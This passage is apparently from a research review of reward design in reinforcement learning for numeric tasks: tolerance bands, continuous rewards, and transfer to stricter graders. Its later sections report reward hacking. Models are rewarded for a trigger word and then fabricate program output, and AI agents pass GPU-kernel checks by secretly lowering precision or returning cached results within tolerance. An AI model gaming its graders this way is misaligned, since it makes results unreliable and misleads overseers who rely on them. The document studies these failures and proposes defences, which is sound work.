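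Correlation may also hide some of the effect, because a model that rated every photograph 0.4 points too high would have the same correlation as one without that bias. Random errors would lower the correlation, so the results suggest that wide bands didn't make the scores much noisier. But they can't show whether the scores were too high or too low overall, and Li and colleagues don't report the average error in points.

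Much narrower or wider bands would presumably fail. With a half-width of 2, a model could always earn the reward by answering 3. A half-width close to zero would require an exact match.

### Continuous rewards for estimates

Ma, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Eval-R1*, compared a continuous reward with one that pays only for a correct answer. Their models judge how good an AI-generated image is and how well it fits the text prompt. For scores from 0 to 10, the continuous reward is

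$$R = 1 - \frac{2|x-y|}{10},$$

so an answer that is off by one point earns 0.8 and one that is off by five earns 0. The binary reward gives 1 for a correct score and 0 for any other. All other settings were the same.

On Ma and colleagues' main test, the rank correlation with human scores was 58.74 out of 100 with the continuous reward and 47.25 with the binary one. On a second test, of a quality the model had not trained on, it was 69.03 with the continuous reward and 61.03 with the binary one. Elsewhere the paper gives 58.13 for the same model on the main test and 58.74 for a version with extra training, so the main-test gap may be 10.9 points instead of 11.5. They don't report repeat runs for this comparison, but the gap is large and appears on both tests.

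The result is good evidence against using exact match for human ratings, since people rarely agree on them exactly. It is not much evidence about tolerance bands, because no model was trained with one. A band of one or two points would also have given credit to near misses and might have closed much of the gap. In Jiao and colleagues' experiments on spatial reasoning, a smooth reward alone did not beat a binary one.

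When Ma and colleagues' models instead chose the better of two images, the choice of reward mattered much less. Accuracy was 66.07% with a continuous reward for the model's stated preference and 65.19% with a binary one. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because there were only three possible answers: the first image, the second image or a tie. With so few options, a model often earns credit even under a binary reward.

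Differences in a continuous reward also have to reflect real differences between answers. *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation* (2026) rewarded a model for describing an object in a way that distinguishes it from its surroundings. A binary version of this reward beat two continuous ones, which the paper attributes to noise and changes of scale in the continuous scores. Those scores measured meaning rather than numerical error, so the result applies only indirectly to numeric tasks, but noise could also be a problem in estimation tasks with unreliable reference answers.

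*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* trained a chart-reading model with a continuous reward that falls to 0 at a relative error of 2%. The larger version scored 58.3% before training, 61.9% after supervised training, and 66.0% after supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The paper didn't compare different rewards, so these results don't show whether a continuous reward does better than a flat 2% band, which might have produced the same gain.

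A flat band would probably have provided plenty of signal too. The reinforcement learning training set contained only 3,400 questions, and the model had answered each one correctly in some tries and wrongly in others. Many groups would therefore have contained both accepted and rejected answers, leaving less for partial credit to add. The benchmark also counts any answer within 2% as correct, so it can't show whether the continuous reward made answers more accurate inside the band.

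It is not even clear which curve the model trained on. The paper's formula is

$$R = \left(1 - \frac{e}{0.02}\right)^2,$$

where $e$ is the relative error. With a reference of 100, an answer of 101 earns 0.25. But the text describes a curve that is gentle for small errors and steep near the limit. The formula $1 - (e/0.02)^2$ would have that shape, and it would give the same answer 0.75, the value quoted earlier. The first curve pushes hard for the last bit of accuracy, while the second is closer to a flat band.

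The 2% limit comes from a study of how accurately people read charts. This is a sensible basis for an estimation task because it ties the band's width to an achievable error. According to the paper, people's estimates consistently fall within 2%, yet its own human participants met that standard only 78.6% of the time. The limit is therefore stricter than typical human performance on at least some of the charts.

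### Training directly on the numerical error

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, used the negative squared error as the reward, with no band. Their main experiment covers 100 datasets. In each, a small network predicts a number from a row of a table, writing the number one digit at a time.

Ordinary training treats each digit as a separate right-or-wrong choice. If the correct number is 100, predictions of 101 and 200 each have one wrong digit, even though 101 is far closer. Reinforcement learning can score the finished number instead. With the best version of the method, the typical error (the root mean squared error, on standardised values) fell from 0.548 to 0.519. Three methods that add a penalty for numerically distant digits reached only 0.546 to 0.548. These figures are averages over five runs that varied by about 0.001 to 0.002, which makes this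 one of the better-supported results. Rewarding closeness therefore works better than these ways of training on digits, but Chen and colleagues didn't try an exact-match reward or a tolerance band.

They also tested the algorithm with and without dividing rewards by their standard deviation. In a setting with ordinary decimal digits, the error was 0.563 with the division and 0.548 without it. This supports the concern that such normalisation can do harm when rewards are continuous.

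In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a language model to predict measurements such as the memory a program uses. On one dataset, the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose from 0.935 to 0.967, which is close to perfect. But $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average, was only 0.083. The model put the programs in nearly the right order but got many of the values badly wrong.

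The reward may have contributed to this. Chen and colleagues transformed the values to follow a bell curve before computing the error, so that a few extreme values wouldn't dominate. This also makes large errors on extreme values look smaller. Ma and colleagues also used rank correlation, so their results show that the continuous reward improved the order of the scores, but not necessarily their accuracy.

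Without such a limit, extreme values can dominate the learning signal. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) trains models to predict durations and warns that using raw error as the reward can make training collapse. If four predictions are off by 5, 6, 7 and 600 minutes and the reward is the negative absolute error, their advantages are +0.581, +0.577, +0.573 and −1.73, so the outlier leaves almost no difference between the three good predictions.

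The paper's alternative keeps the reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \left(\frac{|x-y|}{\delta}\right)^{\alpha}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerance and $\alpha$ sets the shape of the curve. An error of half the tolerance earns 0.5 if $\alpha$ is 1, 0.75 if $\alpha$ is 2, and over 0.99 if $\alpha$ is 8. As $\alpha$ grows, the reward approaches a flat band. Having two parameters makes it possible to vary the width and the smoothness separately, which most of the other experiments don't do.

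### Binary and tiered rewards on grade-school mathematics

For derivation tasks, the most direct comparison of a binary reward with credit for numerical closeness is a small one. The blog post *Binary Beats Tiered* describes training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 1,024 problems from GSM8K. After a short round of supervised training, the model trained with GRPO under one of two rewards. One was binary, and the other combined credit for closeness with credit for format:

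| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 8.0 |
| Correct, wrong format | 3.2 |
| Wrong, right format | 1.6 to 2.8, depending on closeness |
| Wrong, wrong format | 0 to 1.2, depending on closeness |
| No number found | 0 |

Accuracy on 660 test problems was 35.9% with the binary reward and 33.2% with the tiered one, a difference of 18 problems. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference. Each reward had only one run. Three later runs by the post's author, with the same binary reward and settings but different random seeds, ranged from 36.1% to 40.0%. The experiment therefore can't show that the binary reward is better.

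It also changes two things at once, since the tiered reward depends on format as well as closeness. A wrong answer in the right format always scores higher than one in the wrong format, however close that one is. *Physics-R1* attributed the weak results of its own five-part reward to this kind of ranking.

The credit for closeness is small compared with the 8.0 points for a correct answer, so it reinforces near misses mainly in groups where every attempt is wrong. If each attempt had a 25% chance of being correct on every problem, only 10% of groups of eight would have no correct attempt. The true share is probably higher because some problems are much harder than others, but the model was already good enough to learn from a binary reward.

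Jha and Kumar's experiment used a model of the same size and similar problems, but it supports the opposite conclusion, since accuracy fell when they removed the credit for close answers. It is the stronger evidence of the two because it included repeat runs, but its credit worked differently from credit under GRPO, so the result may not hold for ordinary RLVR.

There seem to be no larger controlled comparisons on mathematics or physics that vary only the credit given for numerical closeness. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) is a controlled study with the same small model and dataset, but it compares rewards for the final answer with rewards for the intermediate steps and doesn't test credit for a nearby answer.

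Verma's field guide makes the same distinction. It recommends replacing pass/fail rewards with graded ones. For boxes it suggests rewarding overlap, but for mathematics it suggests rewarding the reasoning process rather than a number close to the answer. Verma also warns that a model can raise any continuous reward without getting closer to a correct answer, and describes a run in which the reward held at 0.50 while accuracy fell.

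## Does the skill carry over to new problems and stricter grading?

Suppose a model learns to calculate how heat spreads through a metal rod, and its grader accepts errors of up to 5%. The model could then be tested on a new instance of the problem, such as a rod of a different metal, or on a new kind of problem, such as the flow of water through soil. It could also be tested on the original problem with a stricter error limit of 1%. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two, so each has to be tested separately.

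### Rewarding programs that run or programs that are accurate

Cai and colleagues test their models on new instances and new kinds of problem. The models write Python programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or velocity vary over space and time. The grader runs each program on hidden cases and compares the whole solution with a reference.

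Training started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The first stage was supervised training on 2,048 examples from a collection of 71 standard numerical methods for eight families of equations. The second stage was GRPO on the same families, with eight attempts per prompt. Training and test cases used different combinations of parameters and starting conditions, so even the tests on these eight families measure transfer to new instances. Ten other families appeared only in the tests.

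With the 7-billion model, they compared two rewards. The running-only reward was 1 if the program ran and returned finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy reward multiplied this by $\exp(-e/0.05)$, the smooth reward obtained by averaging over random tolerances. A solution with 1% error earned 0.82, and one with 10% error earned 0.14. In the tests, a program passed a case if its error was at most 1%, whichever reward the model had trained on.

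| Measure | Trained families, running-only | Trained families, accuracy | New families, running-only | New families, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt passes | 58% | 71% | 3% | 10% |
| At least one of eight passes | 76% | 84% | 21% | 33% |
| Median error of the best of eight | about 0.1% | 0.06% | 18% | 13% |

The accuracy reward did better on every measure, but the test was small. The model wrote only eight programs per family, so 3% and 10% are roughly 2 and 8 successful programs out of 80. Cai and colleagues don't report repeat runs either.

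More importantly, this experiment does not compare a tolerance band with a smooth reward. The running-only reward did not depend on the error, which makes it equivalent to a band of infinite width. A program that returned only zeros would have earned the full reward. A band of 1% or 5% would have separated accurate programs from inaccurate ones, and might have matched or beaten the smooth reward.

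The running-only model's best programs still had a median error of only about 0.1% on the trained families, probably because of the supervised training. With the full reward, the best programs from all three model sizes had almost the same median error, about 0.06%, and their errors on individual equations often matched to two or three digits. This suggests that the numerical method largely determines the error, and that the reward mainly changes how often the model picks a good method.

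### What carried over to new equations

The full version of the reward has a third factor, which checks how closely the solution satisfies the equation, compared with the reference solution. This table shows how models trained with this version did on the ten new families.

| Model size | Single attempt passes, before RL | Single attempt passes, after RL | At least one of eight passes, before RL | At least one of eight passes, after RL |
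|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3% | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 11% | 28% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 14% | 21% | 60% | 50% |

"Before RL" means after supervised training only. The running-only reward did not improve the 7-billion-parameter model's results on new equations. Its scores were 3% and 21%, compared with 4% and 28% after supervised training. The share of programs that ran was also lower, at 29% compared with about 34%, so training the model to write programs that run did not carry over to new equations.

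The single-attempt gains look similar across model sizes but come from different equation families. The 14-billion-parameter model's net gain comes entirely from the Gray–Scott equations, which describe two reacting chemicals, where its success rate rose from 25% to 100%. Its changes on the other nine families cancelled out. The 3-billion model's gain comes from the heat equation, and its other results got slightly worse overall. The 7-billion model's gain was spread more evenly, over four families.

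Most of those families recombine parts of the training equations. The heat equation, for example, is a training equation with one term removed. The median error of the 7-billion-parameter model's best programs on the heat equation fell from 21% to 0.008%. Another new equation combines transport, spreading and growth, which all occur in the training families, and the error on it fell from 52.5% to 0.15%. The generated program reused a scheme that the model had learned for a transport equation and added the missing terms.

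However, performance fell on an equation that combines only transport and spreading. Before reinforcement learning, at least one of eight programs passed in 33% of cases in one dimension and 25% in two, but afterwards none passed in either. Cai and colleagues describe the transfer as selective, which seems right, because sharing parts with the training equations was not enough to predict success.

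Some losses came from supervised training, not from the reward. On the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes shallow water waves, the original 7-billion-parameter model succeeded at least once in 56% of cases. That rate fell to zero after supervised training, and reinforcement learning did not restore it.

The 14-billion-parameter model's results show that relying on one measure can mislead. Its single-attempt success rose, but the chance that at least one of eight programs passed fell from 60% to 50%. It stopped solving two families that it had fully solved before and began to partly solve two others. The drop may have occurred because reinforcement learning concentrates the model on fewer methods, which makes its eight attempts more alike.

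### Image ratings across datasets

Image-quality datasets also test transfer to new kinds of problem, because the defects differ from one dataset to another. In *VisualQuality-R1*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images with artificial distortions, then tested it on eight other datasets, including ordinary photographs, digitally sharpened pictures and AI-generated images.

The model gives each image a score from 1 to 5, but the reward depends only on how that score compares with the scores of other images. To compare image A with image B, the grader subtracts B's average score from one of A's scores and divides by a measure of how much the scores vary. It then converts the result into a probability $q$ that A is better. If people rated A higher, the reward for that score is $\sqrt{q}$, which is 0.71 when $q$ is 0.5 and 0.95 when $q$ is 0.9. The final reward is the average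 over all the other images in the batch.

Wu and colleagues compared this continuous reward with a binary version of the same ranking method. They also trained Q-Insight, the model that learned with a fixed tolerance band, on the same images. These are the average correlations with human ratings across the eight test datasets.

| Training reward | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
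| None (original model) | 0.708 | 0.752 |
| Tolerance band (Q-Insight) | 0.766 | 0.803 |
| Binary ranking reward | 0.772 | 0.809 |
| Continuous ranking reward | 0.777 | 0.814 |

The continuous reward added only 0.005 to each correlation, while training with the binary ranking reward had already added about 0.06. Reducing the number of attempts per image from six to four changed the linear correlation by 0.003, so 0.005 is not much larger than the effect of changing a minor setting. The advantage appeared on most of the datasets, but all eight results come from the same two trained models, so they are not independent tests.

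The binary reward may also have given partial credit. If it too was averaged over comparisons, a score that ranked an image correctly against five of seven others would earn 0.71.

Q-Insight differs from the ranking models in several ways, so its lower result is not evidence against tolerance bands in general. It predicts absolute scores, uses a tolerance chosen for the dataset, and also trains to identify the type of distortion. Switching to ranking with a binary reward accounts for about half of the gap between Q-Insight and the best model.

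The two models differed most clearly when Wu and colleagues added a second training dataset. Its ratings ran from 0 to 100, so for Q-Insight they rescaled the ratings to 1 to 5 and used the same tolerance for both datasets. On the seven test datasets not used in training, Q-Insight's average rank correlation fell from 0.751 to 0.738, while the ranking model's rose from 0.762 to 0.774. An absolute band relies on a score of 3 meaning the same thing in every dataset, which rescaling doesn't guarantee.

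The ranking reward avoids that problem by ignoring the absolute values. Adding half a point to every score would change neither the reward nor the correlations. A model trained this way could rank images well and still fail a grader that checks the scores themselves, even one with a fairly wide tolerance.

### From a loose grader to a strict one

A flat band stops rewarding improvement once the model's answers reliably fall inside it. Suppose a model's relative errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2%. Under a 5% band, 98.8% of its attempts pass, so in 82% of groups of 16, every attempt passes and the model learns nothing. A grader with a 1% tolerance would accept only 38% of the same answers. If the standard deviation shrinks to 1%, almost every attempt passes the 5% band and the learning signal disappears, although about a third of the answers would still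 fail the 1% test.

This limit matters only if the model gives answers that the loose grader accepts and the strict one rejects. In the earlier algebra puzzle, the correct answer is 100 and the common mistake gives 93.75. Both a 5% band and an exact match reject 93.75, so either would teach the model to avoid the mistake. Training with a loose band should therefore carry over well on derivation tasks where the right method gives the exact answer and wrong methods miss by a wide margin. It should carry over badly if the model can pass with rough approximations, early rounding or off-by-one counts. A designer can check this before training by sampling the model's answers and counting how many pass the loose grader but fail an exact match.

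No published experiment seems to have trained a language model to give a single number under a loose flat band and then tested it under a strict one. The closest match to the prediction is the box-drawing experiment in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, where the model trained with an overlap threshold of 0.5 reached an overlap of 0.9 in only 2% of cases. That model was an image network choosing each of four numbers from 50 possible values, so it had no reasoning to improve. Giving it more attempts per image during training did not remove the limit, because all overlaps above 0.5 still earned the same reward.

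*SLIC* (2026) trains small language models to adjust analog circuits until they meet a set of specifications. A model trained with a 5% tolerance beat one trained with no tolerance, even when the test required the circuits to meet every target in full. This held on 840 tasks like those in training and on 240 of a different kind. The paper attributes the result to the tolerance making high rewards easier to reach early in training.

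The reward in *SLIC* also included a bonus for successful circuits that exceeded their specifications, so the model still had a reason to improve after it came within 5%. Specifications also differ from reference answers. If an amplifier must have a gain of at least 100, a gain of 110 is better than required, but an answer of 110 to a problem whose solution is 100 is wrong. The result shows that a tolerance can help a model meet a strict standard, but not that the tolerance would have been enough without the bonus.

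Both results make sense if a tolerance helps only a model that rarely meets the strict standard. The box-drawing network could learn from a threshold of 0.75, so the looser threshold only limited its accuracy.

Designers can try to keep the benefit while avoiding the limitation. *MedCalc-R1* uses a smooth reward inside a wide hard limit, so a medical calculation that is far off can still earn some credit, and a closer one earns more. This reward beat the best flat tolerance by 11.63%. *MedLoc-R1* raises its flat threshold during training only when the average reward is high enough and the rewards vary little, which suggests that the model has mastered the current threshold.

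However, a rising reward doesn't guarantee that the model keeps improving. In another experiment, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen3-1.7B to make programs run faster. The reward for a correct program was its speedup, so copying the original scored 1 and doubling its speed scored 2. At the start, 23.5% of attempts were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. Ordinary GRPO taught the model to copy. On new programs, the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a speedup of only 0.98.

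This fits the theory of Shang and colleagues, since copying was common and received a higher reward than the average attempt. The TailRL algorithm splits the credit for each reward level among the attempts that reach it, which gives rare successes more weight. With the same reward, it achieved an average best speedup of 7.7. If a model stops producing better attempts, a smooth reward can therefore leave it stuck at a mediocre level, much as a flat band can.

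On an estimation task, a lower score under a stricter grader may reflect variation in the reference measurements rather than a failure of transfer. For the compounds whose measured solubility varied between laboratories with a standard deviation of 0.58 log units, a model that always predicted the average across laboratories would be within 0.5 log units of a single laboratory's result 61% of the time, assuming the differences follow a bell curve. With a tolerance of 0.1, the same predictions would pass only 14% of the time, and no training reward could raise that figure much.

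## Do models learn to exploit the tolerance?

Suppose someone pulls a one-metre pendulum 40 degrees to one side and lets go. The usual textbook formula for the time of a full swing is $T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, where $L$ is the length and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. It gives 2.006 seconds. But the formula holds only for small swings, and wide ones take longer:

$$T = T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16} + \frac{11\,\theta^4}{3072} + \cdots\right),$$

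where $\theta$ is the release angle in radians. At 40 degrees the true period is 2.069 seconds, so the textbook formula gives an answer that is 3% too short. A grader with a 5% band accepts it, and a model trained with that grader has no reason to take the angle into account.

### Which accepted errors are a problem?

A model that uses the full formula and rounds its answer to 2.07 seconds is off by 0.05%, an error any sensible designer would want to accept. The answer of 2.006 seconds also passes a 5% band, but it comes from a method that ignores part of the problem.

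A model could also use the right method but stop early. The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + \cdots$ approaches 1.645. After 12 terms the sum is 1.565, which is 4.9% too low, so a model trained with a 5% tolerance could learn to stop there. Adding more terms would make the answer more accurate without increasing the reward.

A single answer doesn't always show whether the model rounded or used the small-swing formula, but changing the problem often does. Rounding to three digits causes an error of at most 0.5% at any angle, while the formula's error grows with the angle.

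| Release angle | Error of the small-swing formula | 5% band | 1% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.05% | accepts | accepts |
| 20° | 0.8% | accepts | accepts |
| 40° | 3.0% | accepts | rejects |
| 60° | 6.8% | rejects | rejects |
| 90° | 15.3% | rejects | rejects |

A flat band gives both methods the same reward when their answers fall inside it, but the longer calculation has more chances for error. If the full method lands in the 5% band 85% of the time and the short one 98% of the time, the short one gets more reward on average. Training could then teach a model to drop a correct method it can already use. With a 1% band, the short method gets no reward at 40 degrees.

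A designer who sets a 5% band has arguably accepted errors of 3%, which is reasonable if the designer only needs a rough period. Such errors are still a problem if the designer meant the band to allow for rounding, or hopes the model will learn physics that it can use elsewhere.

### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Random grading errors shrink the reward gap between correct and wrong attempts to 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. While the gap is positive, training mostly slows down. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis by Rad and colleagues in which learning stops when the gap reaches zero and goes backwards when it is negative. In their experiments on code, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. With the gap at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 for a perfect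 grader.

A model can learn to produce the wrong answers that a tolerance band accepts, but it can't learn to trigger random grading errors. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of a model's wrong answers at the start of training. If it accepts them at random, the rate stays at 5%. If it accepts them because they come from the small-swing formula, each acceptance makes the model more likely to use the formula, and the rate can climb towards 100%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

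The most controlled evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, in which Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one kind of error at a time to an otherwise exact grader, then tested the models on exact answers. Before training, each model got about a fifth of the sums right.

| Error added to the grader | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
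|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts relative errors below 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts relative errors below 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen model's score by 3.4 points. A 10% tolerance band lowered it by 16.4 points and lowered OLMo's by 39. These results are more direct evidence than the box-drawing results of what happens when a model trained with a loose grader is tested with a strict one. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the main runs with three random seeds.

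The models did not learn to exploit the tolerance here. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough for the grader to accept. Almost all groups then earned identical rewards, and learning stalled. This also explains why a band ten times as wide did only slightly more harm. Some of the improvement over the untrained model may not come from better arithmetic, since sampling less randomly from the untrained Qwen model raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%.

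### Why one trigger destroyed the skill

The word "python" did far more damage than "Certainly", although the grader treated them identically. After opening with "Certainly", the models mostly did the sum properly, but with "python" they wrote what looked like a program and then made up its output. Training had reinforced everything that came with "python", including this bad way of doing arithmetic.

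To predict which triggers would do this, Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses containing a phrase were better or worse than average under the exact grader. They call this the conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing the phrase $t$ and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would get from an exact grader. They trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases.

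Rewarding a phrase tended to cause collapse if the phrase was common at the start and went with worse answers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and had a negative conditional advantage. The model rewarded for using it ended up repeating the prompt and got 2% of the sums right. "Let me verify" had an equally negative conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of responses, and the model rewarded for it reached 89% accuracy. "To the result" was common and went with better answers, and accuracy levelled off at 68% when it was rewarded.

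A near miss usually comes from mostly correct work, which may be why a tolerance band tends to stall training instead of reversing it. But under the small-swing formula, if a model has a careful habit and a more common quick one, the band could reinforce the quick one, just as training can reinforce a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage.

Collapse did occur with a band in one set of runs, which started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. Accuracy fell during training at every tolerance the researchers tried except 0.01%, where it levelled off. The researchers suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to make it more accurate. That explains a plateau better than a decline, and the paper doesn't establish what caused the decline.

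The researchers also tried one-sided bands, keeping only the half above the correct answer or only the half below it. Either half accepts fewer wrong answers than the whole band, yet the models ended up less accurate. The modal interval explains this. With a symmetric band, the pass rate is highest when a model's answers center on the correct one, but with a one-sided band it is highest when they center to one side. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2% of the correct answer, and the grader accepts anything from the correct answer to 10% above it. The model passes about half the time if its answers center on the correct one, and 98.8% of the time if they center 5% above it.

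Ni and colleagues' lenient threshold for boxes may have had some of this one-sidedness, since they blamed it for oversized boxes.

### A trigger that works half the time

In another set of runs, the grader wrongly rewarded "python" only some of the time. When the probability was 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word at all, and training went almost as well as with the exact grader.

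A made-up answer with a trigger that works half the time earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earns 1. Once a model is good at sums, it earns more by solving them than by using the trigger. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the models were right only a fifth of the time at the start, so the trigger would have earned more then. Presumably they improved at arithmetic before the trigger became common enough to matter.

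Results with the tolerance band also improved as false acceptances became less likely. Accepting a near miss half the time gives it half credit on average. The runs are therefore some evidence that a tiered reward does less damage than a flat band of the same width on a derivation task. The comparison is rough because a fixed half credit would be less noisy than random acceptance.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

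Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training on an imperfect grader makes a model worse. They assume that the grader accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of responses it accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then $p(1-q)$. The reward rises while correctness falls whenever

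$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost because wrong responses make up more of what the grader accepts, and the right side is the correctness gained because it accepts more overall. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 50% to 70%, the reward goes up by a third, but correct responses fall from 30% to 24%.

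They also derive a condition for $q$ to grow, which generally depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the responses are. In a simple case, the model chooses between the full pendulum formula, the short one and a method that always fails, and adjusts a separate score for each. Both formulas earn the same reward, but the one the model uses more often gets more reinforcement. The condition then reduces to $q > 1/2$, so the short formula gains on the full one exactly when it is already more common.

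When options share features, as they do in a language model, correctness can decline even if a smaller share of accepted responses is wrong. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness and reward both improved when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

A test of the theory used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, which had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with those two digits correct and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The hint made the exploit unusually easy to find, and the grader's error wasn't a numerical tolerance, so the result shows that the problem can be severe but doesn't establish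 how severe it usually is.

### Tolerance exploits in numeric code

The incentive to exploit a tolerance band is stronger when the reward also depends on something that can be improved by giving up accuracy. The clearest examples come from GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. A kernel is usually scored on speed, as long as its output matches a reference within a tolerance. Accuracy beyond that tolerance doesn't raise the score and may slow the kernel down.

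In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on 235 kernel-writing problems. In 259 submissions, or 6.4% of the total, the agents did the calculation with lower-precision numbers than the problem specified and then converted the result back. This was the most common exploit in the study. A standard 16-bit number holds about three significant digits and a 32-bit number about seven, so the converted output looks more precise than it is. The agents were searching for fast programs rather than being trained, but a training reward based on the same score would favour the same shortcut.

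Engineers also use lower precision legitimately, and benchmarks have different rules about when to allow it. Lin and colleagues allow it when the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance. The rules in *Omokage* (2026) never count it as an exploit. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a project that switched partway through to a stricter rule than its benchmark's, accepting lower precision only if the program also passed a separate robustness check.

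Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, found a tolerance exploit during reinforcement learning. Their model learned to write programs that stored an earlier result and sometimes returned it for a new input instead of calculating again. The correctness check usually caught this, but in a few cases the old result was within the tolerance of the new one. This can happen when the output barely depends on the particular input. For instance, the average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is nearly always within 0.001 of 0.5, so a stored average from one set of numbers can pass as the average of another.

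Some incorrect programs pass a tolerance check even when no training has pushed the model to exploit it. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that an output of all zeros passes the standard check on 4 of 60 problems in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark. In one, the correct values average about 0.0000025 and the tolerance is 0.01. One generated program for this problem passed after filling in only 0.3% of its output, and it appeared to be 283 times faster than the reference. Another passed even though it divided the data into blocks incorrectly, which made values that should have added up to 1 add up to 384. The researchers considered this program their best result for two days.

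This is a well-known weakness of absolute tolerances when the reference is tiny. It is the reverse of what Xin found for large references, where off-by-one answers were accepted.

### Tighter bands and checks on the working

Narrowing the band can guard against exploitation, but it can also reject correct work. *MKEvolve* (2026) describes a test on two building blocks of language models, calculated in a 16-bit number format. For the first block, a tolerance of 0.001 rejected all 20 correct outputs, while 0.01 accepted all of them but missed two of five planted bugs every time. For the second block, even 0.01 rejected every correct output, and 0.1 always missed two of six bugs. Some of the bugs caused smaller errors than ordinary rounding did, so no tolerance on the final output could have caught them without also rejecting correct outputs.

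Checking the intermediate results, with a separate tolerance for each stage based on the errors of correct runs, caught the bugs in 172 of 220 trials, compared with 125 when only the final output was checked. The stage-by-stage check rejected no correct outputs in the 16-bit tests and one of 40 in the 32-bit tests.

A designer can do something similar with a word problem by asking for the quantity that the shortcut gets wrong. If the pendulum question asks how much longer the swing takes than the small-swing formula predicts, the answer is 3.1% and the shortcut gives 0%. Even a 5% relative band rejects the shortcut's answer.

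Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, measured the effects of tightening the band. For each type of calculation, Sarkar took the largest error in each run of a correct program, found the level that 95% of runs stayed below, and set the tolerance at 1.5 times that level. In the examples Sarkar lists, most of the new tolerances were between 7 and 2,184 times tighter than the originals. The share of buggy outputs caught rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, while false rejections rose from none to 20 of 1,882 correct outputs (1.1%).

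If these errors were random, the reward gap would grow from 0.73 to 0.81, so the trade seems worthwhile. But Sarkar set the tolerances using the same kind of correct runs that later served as the test, and all of them came from one type of graphics card. The false rejection rate could be higher on other kinds of runs or other cards.

### Varied inputs

A wrong method that works on one input often fails on another. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), a companion to Sarkar's study, testing programs on inputs of many shapes and values caught all nine buggy programs and passed all 15 correct ones. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) argues that standard checks miss bugs mainly because of what they test and only secondarily because of where they set the threshold. Some of its checks need no tolerance, such as running a program twice to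 see whether it gives the same answer.

For the pendulum, the designer can vary the release angle. The small-swing formula stays within the 5% band up to about 51 degrees. If the training problems use angles spread evenly from 5 to 90 degrees, a model using the formula earns the reward about 55% of the time, well below the 85% assumed earlier for the full method. If every problem uses an angle below 50 degrees, a model that applies the formula correctly always earns the reward.

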